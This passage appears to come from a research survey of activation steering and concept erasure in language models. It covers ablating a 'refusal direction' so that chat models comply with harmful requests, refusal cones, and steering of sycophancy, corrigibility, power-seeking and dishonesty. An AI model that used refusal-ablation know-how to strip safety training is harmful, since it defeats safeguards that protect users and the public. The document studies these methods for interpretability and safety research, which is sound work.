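Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Understanding and Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models*, applied the projection during text generation. GPT-2 chooses its next word by comparing a vector that summarises the text so far, f, with the embedding e(w) of each candidate word w. They inserted a projection P, computed by iterative nullspace projection from a classifier for gender or religion:

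p(w) ∝ exp(e(w)·Pf)

They then mixed the result with GPT-2's original predictions, because full projection made the text worse. One version adjusted the mix at each word, using more projection when the likely next words, such as "nurse" or "captain", leaned towards one group.

The edit lowered the score on a benchmark of religious stereotypes from 58.0 to 50.0, where 50 means no preference for the stereotyped sentence, with almost no change in language quality. Human judges saw a much smaller difference, rating the fairness of the text at 3.93 out of 5 before the edit and 4.00 after it, although the gap in fairness between religious groups narrowed from 0.74 to 0.59.

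The weak point was the classifier, which was trained on simple templates and was 91.4% accurate on similar sentences but only 53.6% accurate on varied real text. The best version of the classifier reached 63.7% on real text. A projection can remove only what its classifier has found. Liang and colleagues warn that their method reduces bias without guaranteeing safety.

This method removed a direction in a working language model three years before the refusal paper. But it did so at the very end of the network, so it changed GPT-2's choice of words without affecting how the model had processed the text.

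### Removal at every layer

Iterative nullspace projection deletes too much to be used at every layer of a network. In one layer of BERT, it deleted 360 dimensions without fully removing part of speech, while LEACE needed to delete only 17. With its smaller edit, *LEACE* introduced "concept scrubbing", which removes a concept from the input to every layer. The procedure works from the first layer to the last and computes each edit on activations that the previous edits have already changed. Otherwise, the later edits would be fitted to activations that no longer occur.

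The test removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion parameters and from the smaller Pythia models. It measured how many bits were needed to encode each byte of text, a number that falls as the model's predictions improve. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the number rose from 0.69 to 1.73, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method, which didn't adjust for correlations between features, raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 of a model that predicts from token frequency alone. Researchers using only the older method would have greatly overestimated how much LLaMA depends on part of speech.

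*LEACE* ends with a call for experiments on concepts much narrower than part of speech, to check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. The refusal paper reports roughly that kind of experiment.

### Refusal as a single direction

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families. The models' developers had trained them to decline harmful requests, some by fine-tuning on examples and others by optimising for human preferences. For each model, the team subtracted the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean activation on harmful ones, and tested the resulting direction in two ways.

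They first tested whether the direction was necessary for refusal. They projected it out of the residual stream at every layer and token, then gave the models 100 harmful instructions. The models refused far fewer of these than they did without the edit, when they refused nearly all of them.

The second test was whether the direction was sufficient to cause refusal. They added it at one layer while giving each model 100 harmless instructions. The models would normally have followed these instructions, but they began to refuse them as well. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that it could not provide them because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

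The team counted refusals by looking for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method doesn't distinguish helpful answers from garbled ones, so they also used a separate model, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each response was harmful. Both measures indicated that substantive answers had replaced the refusals. The edit also had little effect on the models' other abilities, so general damage is an unlikely explanation for the drop in refusals.

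Little in Arditi and colleagues' procedure was new. Bolukbasi's team had projected out a direction in 2016, Haghighatkhah's team had combined the projection with a difference of means in 2022, and concept scrubbing had edited every layer of a language model in 2023. Amnesic probing had already removed information from a model to test whether the model relied on it. Concept scrubbing computes a new edit for each layer, and Arditi and colleagues simplified this by using one fixed direction throughout the network.

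Part of the result also follows from the mathematics. With two groups of prompts, removing the difference of means always erases the linear distinction between them at the place where one measured it, so it isn't a discovery about language models that a single direction can do this.

The theorem doesn't predict how the model will behave after the direction is removed. Refusal mostly disappeared in all 13 models after they lost one dimension out of thousands, which was a new and important empirical finding. It would have been reasonable to expect refusal to survive, because the later layers are non-linear, the groups may differ along other directions at other layers and tokens, and BERT's later layers had been able to rebuild a property after its removal. Developers had also deliberately trained these models to refuse, using many kinds of harmful request. Arditi and colleagues took the result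 as evidence that current safety training is brittle.

### Several directions for refusal

The experiments don't establish that the direction is the whole mechanism, although the words "necessary" and "sufficient" suggest it. Other components may be necessary too, just as a car needs both its battery and its fuel. The method also couldn't have found more than one direction, because the difference between two averages is always a single vector.

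*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) searched for more, using optimisation instead of averages. It looked for sets of perpendicular directions b₁, b₂ and so on such that every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + …, with no λ below zero

also controls refusal. Such a set of combinations is called a cone. With two directions, it contains every arrow in the quarter-circle between them. The test drew 256 directions from each cone and removed them one at a time. Cones of up to five dimensions worked in all the models tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families.

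This is compatible with the 2024 experiments, since each of these directions could pass the same tests, but it undermines the idea that the direction was unique. If removing either of two perpendicular directions stops most refusals, the other was not enough to produce those refusals by itself.

Models also refuse for reasons other than harm. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate difference of means for each of 11 categories, including hate speech and help with crimes, but also questions too vague to answer and requests that assume the model has a body. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two such directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6 (an angle of roughly 53 to 66 degrees), and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. The directions for safety refusals clustered together, apart from those for requests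 that were vague or beyond the model's abilities.

However, adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. The model refused more harmful requests, but it also mistakenly refused more harmless ones. The directions differed mainly in how they made the model decline, for example by citing a policy or asking for missing details.

The geometry may partly explain this. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine of 0.5, adding one unit of the first also adds half a unit of the second, so raising the coefficient pushes the model along both. Removal needs a more accurate direction, because projecting out the first direction leaves the second with √(1 − 0.5²), or about 87%, of its length.

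When Joad and colleagues projected out the safety direction, refusals on safety grounds largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the test prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. The team then analyzed the activations with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. They found a core of features common to many kinds of refusal, plus others specific to a topic or style. A single direction therefore summarizes whether a model refuses on safety grounds well, but is a poor summary of refusal in general.

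Another correction concerns what the 2024 direction represents. Harmful instructions differ from harmless ones in two ways: the model may represent them as harmful, and it usually refuses them. A difference of means between the two groups can't separate harmfulness from refusal. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026) report in *Minionese* that Zhao and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that worked on text autoencoders, found a direction for harmfulness at the instruction itself and another for refusal at the tokens that follow it. They also found evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Gemma's reply about yoga is hard to assign to either direction, since the model both declined the request and called yoga dangerous.

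## Larger models and safety-related behaviours

Arditi and colleagues removed refusal from models with up to 72 billion parameters, roughly 600 times as many as the GPT-2 model that Subramani and colleagues had steered two years earlier. The target of steering had also changed, from the sentiment of restaurant reviews to whether a chat model helps with harmful requests.

| Work | Largest model in measured steering tests | What it steered |
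|---|---|---|
| Dathathri and colleagues, 2019 | GPT-2 (345 million) | Topic, sentiment, toxicity |
| Subramani and colleagues, 2022 | GPT-2 (117 million) | Exact sentences, sentiment, style |
| Hernandez and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-J (6 billion) | Facts about people and things |
| Turner and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 3 (8 billion), in a later version | Topic, sentiment, toxicity |
| Li and colleagues, 2023 | LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna (7 billion) | Truthfulness |
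| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 Chat and Vicuna (13 billion) | Honesty, morality, power-seeking, harmlessness and others |
| Panickssery and colleagues, 2023 | Llama 2 Chat (13 billion) | Sycophancy, corrigibility, refusal and four others |
| Arditi and colleagues, 2024 | Qwen Chat (72 billion) | Refusal |

Model size grew unevenly. The first activation addition post used GPT-2-XL, which is a quarter the size of GPT-J, the model Hernandez and colleagues had edited a month earlier. Turner's team then repeated their demonstrations on GPT-J and on a 13-billion-parameter Llama.

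Steering requires access to a model's activations, which Turner and colleagues note that commercial interfaces generally don't provide. Researchers outside the large companies therefore had to use models with public weights. These models became much larger in 2023, when Meta released LLaMA and Llama 2 in sizes up to 65 and 70 billion parameters respectively. The increase in model size shown in the table is probably due more to these releases than to the methods.

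### Steering still works in large models

The difference of means is calculated the same way in a model of any size, although an activation has 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2 and 4,096 in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Whether the edit still changes the output of a larger model has to be tested.

In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) report the broadest test, in which they steered 17 models from five developers, ranging from 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. For a concept such as Paris, they subtracted the average activation on neutral text from the average on sentences about Paris. They then added the difference to the model's activations and measured whether words for Paris became more probable relative to words for a control, such as Tokyo. The average effect was significantly positive at every size. Most of the concepts tested were simple ones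 rather than safety-related behaviours, but the refusal experiments also succeeded in all 13 models they covered.

### Does steering weaken with size?

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, concluded that it does. They applied contrastive activation addition to the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat, using multiple-choice questions about refusing harmful requests. One question asks for help stealing money, and the model can either decline or offer tips. They steered one layer at a time, tried every layer, and recorded the largest effect for each model. Their summary of the results is

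y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x is the number of parameters in billions. This gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest, so nearly all of the decline comes between 7 and 13 billion. The formula also has three adjustable constants and only three models to fit, so a close fit tells us little about other sizes.

Ali and colleagues suspect that a larger model's extra computation after the edit weakens the vector's effect. But they didn't vary the strength of the edit, and a larger model may simply need a stronger one.

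In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) varied the steering strength in the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The steered behaviour increased at strengths up to about 2 in the smaller model and up to about 6 in the larger one, and both reached the same peak. The two curves had similar shapes, but the larger model needed more strength for the same effect. A researcher who tried only a strength of 1 would therefore have found a weaker effect in the larger model.

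Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage from steering better, because the 70-billion-parameter model's answers stayed coherent at higher strengths. Their MMLU results conflict with this conclusion. At a strength of 2, vectors computed from 89 examples raised the smaller model's score by 3.7% on average and lowered the larger model's by 8.4%.

An uncalibrated strength can also make steering seem to improve with size. When Wu, Zhao and Chen used the same layer and coefficient throughout the Qwen3 family, the effect rose steadily from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But the length of the added vector varied between 12% and 27% of the length of the activations, with no clear relation to size. The same coefficient was thus a much bigger push in some models than in others. They corrected for this with

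x′ = x + c·‖x‖·u

where u is the direction with length 1 and ‖x‖ is the typical length of an activation at that layer. The coefficient c then means the same thing in every model. They also chose the layer and strength on some concepts and tested them on others.

With these corrections, the effect grew by 0.31 for each doubling in model size, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.73. The trend is not statistically significant, but a moderate improvement with size can't be ruled out. Differences between model families were much larger. The effect was 22.9 in a Gemma 2 model with 27 billion parameters and 4.5 in a Llama model with 70 billion.

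Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, found that steering improved somewhat with model size in the Pythia family. Between 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters, the number of steerable concepts rose from 5 to 9 out of 23, and the average increase in the target word's probability rose from 0.011 to 0.037. Both the number of steerable concepts and Billa's measure of how accessible they are levelled off from 2.8 billion parameters. Billa added the raw difference of means, so some of the improvement may come from a larger added vector rather than a more responsive model.

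The results also depend on the choice of measure. *Adaptive Activation Steering* (2024) builds on *Inference-time intervention* by using several truth directions and adjusting the steering strength to the text. The paper tested this method on LLaMA models of four sizes and concludes that steering alone doesn't scale well beyond 7 billion parameters, because larger models increasingly reply that they have no comment. When the prompt included example questions and answers, steering raised the combined score at every size. The last column below is the combined score divided by the truth score.

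| LLaMA | Truthful | Truthful × informative | Informative (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 43.2% → 54.2% | 39.5% → 46.6% | 91% → 86% |
| 13 billion | 51.3% → 67.0% | 43.4% → 46.0% | 85% → 69% |
| 33 billion | 52.0% → 65.2% | 42.8% → 49.6% | 82% → 76% |
| 65 billion | 58.1% → 72.3% | 48.8% → 50.4% | 84% → 70% |

Truthfulness improved slightly more in the three larger models than in the smallest. But the largest model's combined score rose by only 1.6 points, because that model also gave far fewer informative answers. Whether the method appears to scale therefore depends on which of the two scores is used.

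Arditi and colleagues' work on refusal also includes a comparison by model size. They edited the models' weights to remove the refusal direction, then measured how often the edited models complied with 159 harmful requests.

| Edited model | Complied, with default system prompt | Complied, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 4.4% | 62.9% |
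| Qwen, 7 billion | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen, 72 billion | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edit was less effective in the larger Llama 2 models but about equally effective in Qwen models of every size. Without the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), most of the drop in Llama 2 came between the models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, much as Ali and colleagues found. Their "scaling law" may therefore describe Llama 2 more than language models in general.

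Size may also matter less than the behaviour a researcher tries to steer. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cites Tan and colleagues, who found that a steering vector's success often depends more on the dataset used to build it than on the model. If so, clean contrasting examples would help a researcher more than a larger model would.

### Behaviours that come from chat training

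Chat training mattered more than model size in giving researchers refusal behaviour to steer. GPT-2 continues whatever text it receives and has no policy of declining requests, so there was no refusal to remove from it. The smallest model in the refusal work has 1.8 billion parameters, only slightly more than GPT-2-XL, but it refuses harmful requests because its developers trained it to do so.

Chat training also made some of the contrasts possible. Zou and colleagues used chat models to study functions such as honesty because their contrasting prompts work only if the model follows instructions. Sycophancy requires a user for the model to agree with. When Panickssery and colleagues asked Llama 2 Chat about eating only dessert at every meal, the model called it a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector and warned about sugar and calories when they subtracted it.

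The evidence that size matters is stronger for truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, reading vectors identified more true answers in the largest Llama 2 Chat model than in the smaller ones, but the answers it rated most probable were no more accurate. Zou and colleagues take such gaps as evidence of dishonesty, which they define as asserting something other than what the model believes, and suggest that larger models may be less honest. If they are right, steering could improve truthfulness more in larger models.

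But a model may give a popular misconception a high probability because people often write it, which is not obviously lying. Zou's team also didn't steer the largest model on this benchmark, so it is unclear whether the wider gap makes that model easier to improve.

### From sentiment to sycophancy

The move to safety-related targets was more gradual than the methods' names suggest. Dathathri and colleagues had already reduced toxicity in 2019, and Turner and colleagues, who developed the earliest of the five safety-motivated methods, mostly kept the targets of earlier work. They measured topic, sentiment and toxicity, and they name these tasks as one of the differences between their work and that of Zou's team. Their edit lowered the average toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112 in OPT, a 6.7-billion-parameter model, and from 0.114 to 0.108 in Llama 3.

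Later steering targets, such as sycophancy and corrigibility, are harder to measure than earlier ones. A classifier can judge a review's sentiment from its words, and anyone can see whether a face is smiling. But sycophancy depends on how an answer relates to the user's opinion, and corrigibility depends on what a model would do if somebody tried to change it. Researchers therefore often resort to asking the model how it would behave.

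### What a multiple-choice score measures

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested the seven behaviours from contrastive activation addition in four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The score for each question is

score = p(matching) / (p(matching) + p(opposite))

where the two probabilities are those of the answer that shows the behaviour and the answer that shows its opposite. Everything else the model might write drops out of the calculation. If the matching answer has a probability of 2% and the opposite one 1%, the score is 67%, even though the model would almost certainly write something else.

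A higher score shows that the model has become more likely to choose one described answer over another, but not that it would act that way. One question Hao and colleagues used to measure power-seeking is whether more power and influence would help the model achieve its objectives. A model could agree because the statement is plausible, even if it has no tendency to seek power.

The test also resembles the data used to compute the vector. Panickssery and colleagues compute the vector at the answer letter and then measure the probability of answer letters, so success may partly reflect the multiple-choice format. Testing on new questions in the same format does little to rule this out. In Raj's experiments, the settings that worked best on one set of questions worked about equally well on another (a rank correlation of 0.945), but the effects carried over unevenly to free text.

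Hao and colleagues found even less transfer. They wrote 540 questions resembling ordinary requests, such as whether leaders should centralise decisions in a crisis, and had Llama 3 judge the answers. Steering made no obvious difference at either model size. Panickssery's team had better free-text results, but they mostly reused their multiple-choice questions with the answer options removed.

In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, vectors from every type of prompt raised the average score, but 29% to 43% of individual examples moved the wrong way. In the six least steerable datasets, about half did.

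Zou and colleagues used an interactive test, which comes closer to measuring behaviour. They had Llama 2 Chat play 30 text-based games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that scores a player's choices for immorality and power-seeking. They edited the model with trained low-rank matrices rather than a fixed vector.

| Llama 2 Chat | Immorality: reduce / none / increase | Power: reduce / none / increase |
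|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 93.5 / 100.2 / 110.0 | 100.0 / 106.2 / 108.0 |
| 13 billion | 92.4 / 96.6 / 97.6 | 99.9 / 105.4 / 105.5 |

Steering reduced both tendencies in both models without hurting their overall success in the games. The changes were modest, and trying to increase power-seeking in the larger model had almost no effect. But the scores are based on choices that have consequences within a game, which are better evidence about behaviour than a preference between two answer letters.

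### Did the safety aim change the technique?

The safety aim influenced the tests more than the formulas, which stayed the same whether the target was a smile or corrigibility. A safety edit is of little use if it ruins the model, so researchers began checking for lost abilities. Panickssery and colleagues turned MMLU questions into a choice between two answers. Llama 2 Chat gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing would give 0.50, so the worst case lost nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing, though the researchers consider the effect minor.

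Raj made the check stricter by choosing the strongest edit that kept the loss of accuracy on three benchmarks within a fixed limit, then testing it on new questions. Only 37.5% of the edits still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit when it was one percentage point, compared with 72.7% when it was three.

Panickssery and colleagues also propose using the same kind of edit for a new safety purpose, deliberately steering a model towards bad behaviour to look for failures that ordinary prompts don't reveal. If a little steering is enough to produce the behaviour, it may also appear in normal use.

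### Open models and commercial ones

All five methods were developed on models with public weights. Three of the six people who developed contrastive activation addition worked at Anthropic, but the team tested it on Meta's Llama 2 rather than Anthropic's Claude. By 2025, Hao and colleagues saw early signs of practical use, such as a steering interface from the interpretability company Goodfire.

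Developers can apply the same edits to their own commercial models, since they have access to the activations. Outside researchers usually can't repeat these experiments, so they rely on the developer's account or assume that results from open models carry over to commercial ones. The differences between Llama 2 and Qwen are a reason to be careful with that assumption.

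## Results against prompting and training

Most of the results so far compare a steered model with the same model unsteered. But a user who wants a more truthful or less toxic model can also try prompting or fine-tuning. Li and colleagues found that example questions in the prompt helped plain LLaMA more than their edit did, and the original steering methods also did worse in most later comparisons.

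### A record claimed and withdrawn

In the October 2024 version of their paper, Turner and colleagues claimed state-of-the-art results for activation addition on two tasks, making text less toxic and turning negative film reviews positive. They tested toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out abusive text. Steering lowered OPT's toxicity score to 0.112, compared with 0.122 for the best competing method. However, they took the competing methods' scores from other papers, and two of those scores came from steering versions of GPT-2 instead of OPT.

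For a later conference version, Turner and colleagues compared the methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and added a second dataset, /pol/, named after a message board notorious for abuse. The results did not support their claim, as they acknowledge in the abstract.

| Method | RealToxicityPrompts: toxicity | Disfluency | /pol/: toxicity | Disfluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.127 | 16.0 | 0.323 | 19.3 |
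| Activation addition | 0.101 | 20.4 | 0.305 | 48.0 |
| Best rival | 0.090 | 16.1 | 0.205 | 18.7 |

On RealToxicityPrompts, activation addition cut toxicity by about 20%, while the best competing method, which combines the predictions of several models with those of a classifier, cut it by 29%. On /pol/, the cuts were 6% and 37%, and all five other methods in the comparison beat activation addition. Activation addition also more than doubled disfluency on /pol/, measured as the perplexity that another language model assigns to the text.

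The sentiment results were better. Activation addition turned 34.9% of negative reviews positive, compared with 20.0% for the unsteered model, 24.6% for a prompt and 45.9% for the best competing method. It beat prompting, but it raised disfluency from 18.5 to 29.3, while the prompt left disfluency almost unchanged.

### How AxBench scores a method

Until 2025, most teams tested their steering methods on their own data. Wu and colleagues built AxBench, a benchmark of 500 concepts, to compare many methods on the same data, using the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2. They took the concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, from the labels of features in sparse autoencoders trained on those models.

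1. GPT-4o-mini writes 72 answers that bring in the concept, and the Gemma model itself answers 72 other instructions normally.
2. Each method uses these 144 examples to find a direction or train an edit. Sparse autoencoders come ready-made, so they need only a choice of feature.
3. For detection, the method scores about 72 new texts. Some are deliberately hard, using a related word in a different sense.
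4. For steering, the method edits Gemma at 14 different strengths while it answers ten ordinary instructions. Five of these serve to choose the strength, and the other five give the score.

A judge model rates each steered answer 0, 1 or 2 for the presence of the concept (a), relevance to the instruction (b) and fluency (c). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

score = 3 / (1/a + 1/b + 1/c)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but a fluent essay about the bridge that ignores the user's question scores 0. The formula therefore heavily penalises a method that forces the concept in and makes the answer worse.

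For comparison, Wu and colleagues also had a language model write a prompt for each concept that told Gemma to include the concept. They put this prompt before the user's instruction.

### Prompting first, averages far behind

The table gives averages over two layers of each model. A detection score of 0.5 is chance.

| Method | What it uses | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A written instruction | 0.929 | 0.894 |
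| LoReFT | Small trained edits to activations | – | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Training of all weights (smaller model only) | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Small trained matrices added to the weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | Averages of the two groups | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
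| Sparse autoencoder, selected | The feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear artificial tomography | Principal component of paired differences | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component analysis | Principal component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | Weights of a trained classifier | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Supervised steering vector | One vector trained to make the examples likely | 0.912 | 0.026 |

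Prompting steered the models best by a wide margin. The difference of means, which three of the five safety-motivated methods use, scored about a quarter as high, and linear artificial tomography about a seventh. Prompting's score also rose with model size, from around 0.7 in the smaller Gemma to almost 1.1 in the larger one.

The difference of means, the probe and ReFT-r1 were statistically tied for first on detection. The task may have been fairly easy, because a classifier that only counted words scored 0.914.

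The results in the steering column are not conclusive, partly because the data put the difference of means at a disadvantage. GPT-4o-mini wrote the examples with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, in response to different instructions, so the averages probably also differ in writing style and subject. Panickssery and colleagues had used matched questions to avoid this kind of problem.

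The concepts are also very different from honesty or refusal. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the autoencoder labels tend to describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that AxBench samples its test instructions from a general collection instead of designing them for each concept. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) argues that the benchmark checks for side effects only through fluency and instruction following, so it could miss an edit that makes the model less safe.

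Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suggest that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair because developers train chat models to follow instructions. That explains why prompting does better, but it doesn't help a user for whom prompting works better.

### Good detectors that steer badly

The two sparse autoencoder rows show that better detection does not always improve steering. Choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly.

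In the case of probes, the cause is the correction for noise described earlier. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this by varying the amount of correction:

w = (C + λI)⁻¹·(mean(with) − mean(without))

C is the covariance within the groups, I is the identity matrix, and λ controls the correction. In the earlier example, the means differed by (2, 2) and the variances were 1 and 4. With λ = 0, w is (2, 0.5), the direction of a fully trained probe. With λ = 2, w points along (2, 1), and as λ grows, it approaches the direction of the difference of means.

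In Li and colleagues' comparison, the difference of means might have beaten the probe partly because it was a stronger edit. Sadeghi and Becker controlled for this by comparing all directions at strengths that changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for detection. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths in each model, the pattern held in 59 of 60 cases.

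For sentiment, an intermediate direction had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for detection and steering matched.

Other concepts are hard to steer because of how the model encodes them. Billa found that a non-linear probe can read some concepts from the activations even though their difference of means has little influence on the output words. Steering towards a continent raised the probability of the target word by up to 0.77 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, while the gain for concepts related to odd and even numbers was typically below 0.01.

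### Inputs that move the wrong way

A steering method can have a reasonable average effect and still fail in many cases. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested contrastive activation addition on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 Chat and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. They varied the multiplier from −1.5 to 1.5 and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched the behaviour. They defined steerability as the slope of this preference against the multiplier. A negative slope means the vector has the opposite of the intended effect.

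If 55% of the questions have a slope of 2 and the other 45% have a slope of −1, the average is 0.65, which looks like success. In several of the real datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes.

The answer format caused some of this variation. Tan and colleagues had randomised the letters, so the difference between "A" and "B" should have cancelled out of the vector. But the model was still easier to steer towards B on one corrigibility dataset and towards A on one self-awareness dataset. Balancing the training data can't fix this, because the bias is in how the model responds to the vector.

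Steering vectors that had worked before mostly still worked when new instructions were added to the prompt, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly with and without the new instructions. This is awkward for safety work, which often aims to produce behaviour that the model doesn't normally show.

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, argue that common tests make steering look more successful than it is. They want tests to use open-ended text, account for the probabilities the model assigns to text, allow comparisons between behaviours, and include an unsteered baseline. In one example, they steered Llama 2 Chat towards corrigibility and asked whether it would authorise a change to a more formal tone. It agreed when given options A and B, but without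 the options it replied that it couldn't change its tone "without proper authorization", even though the user was offering that authorization.

They then measured how steering changed the likelihood of answers that GPT-4 had written to 50 open-ended prompts. The figures below are in rescaled log-likelihood and cover the quarter of answers on which the unsteered model had the most room to improve.

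| Edit | Rise for matching answers | Fall for opposite answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inference-time intervention, truthfulness | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Contrastive activation addition, corrigibility | −0.01 | 0.04 |
| Contrastive activation addition, preference for immediate reward | −0.02 | 0.05 |

The two contrastive vectors made the unwanted answers less likely without making the wanted ones more likely. This could still help suppress toxic text, but "steering towards corrigibility" implies that corrigible answers become more likely. The evidence comes from only one model, and Pres and colleagues acknowledge that Llama may rate GPT-4's sentences differently from its own.

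Steering can also have a real effect that doesn't show in the output. After steering towards immediate reward, the model's answer was still to take "the latter option" and wait for a better car. But the probability of the word "immediate" had risen to 0.39, equal to that of "latter", while in the unsteered model it was not among the ten most likely words. Another random sample could easily have produced "immediate" instead.

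### Warning signs in the training data

Joschka Braun's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examines whether the activations used to build the vector can predict these failures. It covers 36 datasets on which Tan and colleagues had found very uneven results. One predictor of reliable steering is close agreement among the pairs' activation differences, measured as the average cosine between each difference and the finished vector.

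If the differences d₁ to d_N all have length 1 and their average is v, this agreement is simply the length of v:

(1/N) Σᵢ dᵢ·v/‖v‖ = v·v/‖v‖ = ‖v‖

The value is 1 for a hundred identical differences and about 0.1 for a hundred unrelated ones in a space with thousands of dimensions. Unrelated differences score above zero because each one is included in the average it is compared with.

The other predictor is how well the steering direction separates texts with the behaviour from texts without it. Datasets with better separation were easier to steer. If the two groups' average positions along the direction are 3 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 1, they overlap only slightly. If the standard deviation is 6, many texts without the behaviour lie further along the direction than many texts with it.

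The thesis concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The correlations don't prove this, but they are useful because a researcher can check both predictors before generating any text.

In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at ordinary strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. Raising the steering multiplier to 8 almost always shifted the model's preference between the answers, but it often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

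### Trained edits catch up with prompting

By 2026, some methods had outperformed prompting on AxBench. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) treated a prompt as an edit to a model's activations. They ran a model on the same response with and without a steering prompt and computed the difference in activations. The prompt strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others, whereas an ordinary steering vector is applied with equal strength to every token.

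Their own edit imitates the prompt by adjusting the push for each token:

x′ = x + α·max(0, w·x + b)·z

Here z is the steering direction, and w and b determine how much of z to add, given the activation x. They trained z, w and b by gradient descent at every layer to bring the edited activations close to those the prompt would have produced. They compared the results on the concepts from layer 20 of each Gemma model.

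| Method | Gemma 2, 2 billion | Gemma 2, 9 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| One trained vector (RePS, 2025) | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Trained edit for each token, every layer | 0.871 | 1.120 |

The new edit beat prompting on both models, although the smaller model's answers became noticeably less relevant. It also did slightly better than prompting at producing traits such as malice and sycophancy in three other models. At the same level of coherence, the trait scores were 84 to 96 for the edit, 72 to 96 for prompting, and 29 to 35 for the difference of means. For instructions about format, such as dividing an answer into sections, prompting beat every edit on two of the four models tested.

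Sparse autoencoders also improved on their original AxBench result when their features were better labelled. Jørgensen and Hansen used the tags on Stack Exchange posts, instead of the automatic labels, to work out which feature stood for which topic. Steering with these features came close to the LoRA score but stayed below prompting, which suggests that the original result was partly due to poor labels.

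These gains don't extend to the methods of 2023. The edits that beat prompting all depend on gradient descent, which Turner's team had set out to avoid. The plain difference of means is still far behind.

Trained steering vectors don't always keep their advantage over prompting. Alexander Turner and Mark Kurzeja described a later attempt to steer Google's Gemini models as "largely negative". Their trained vectors had outperformed prompting on TruthfulQA with an early version of Gemini 1.5, but an updated version learned so well from examples in the prompt that the advantage disappeared. Turner credited Greenblatt with having been more sceptical.

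### Reasons to steer anyway

Turner and colleagues no longer base their case on benchmark scores. One of their arguments is that activation addition takes few resources. This is a strong argument for it over fine-tuning, because it needs only two prompts and no backward passes, but a weaker one over prompting, which they concede takes even fewer resources. *On representation steering* (2025), a note by AxBench's first author, warns against vague claims of efficiency and recommends always starting with a prompt as the baseline.

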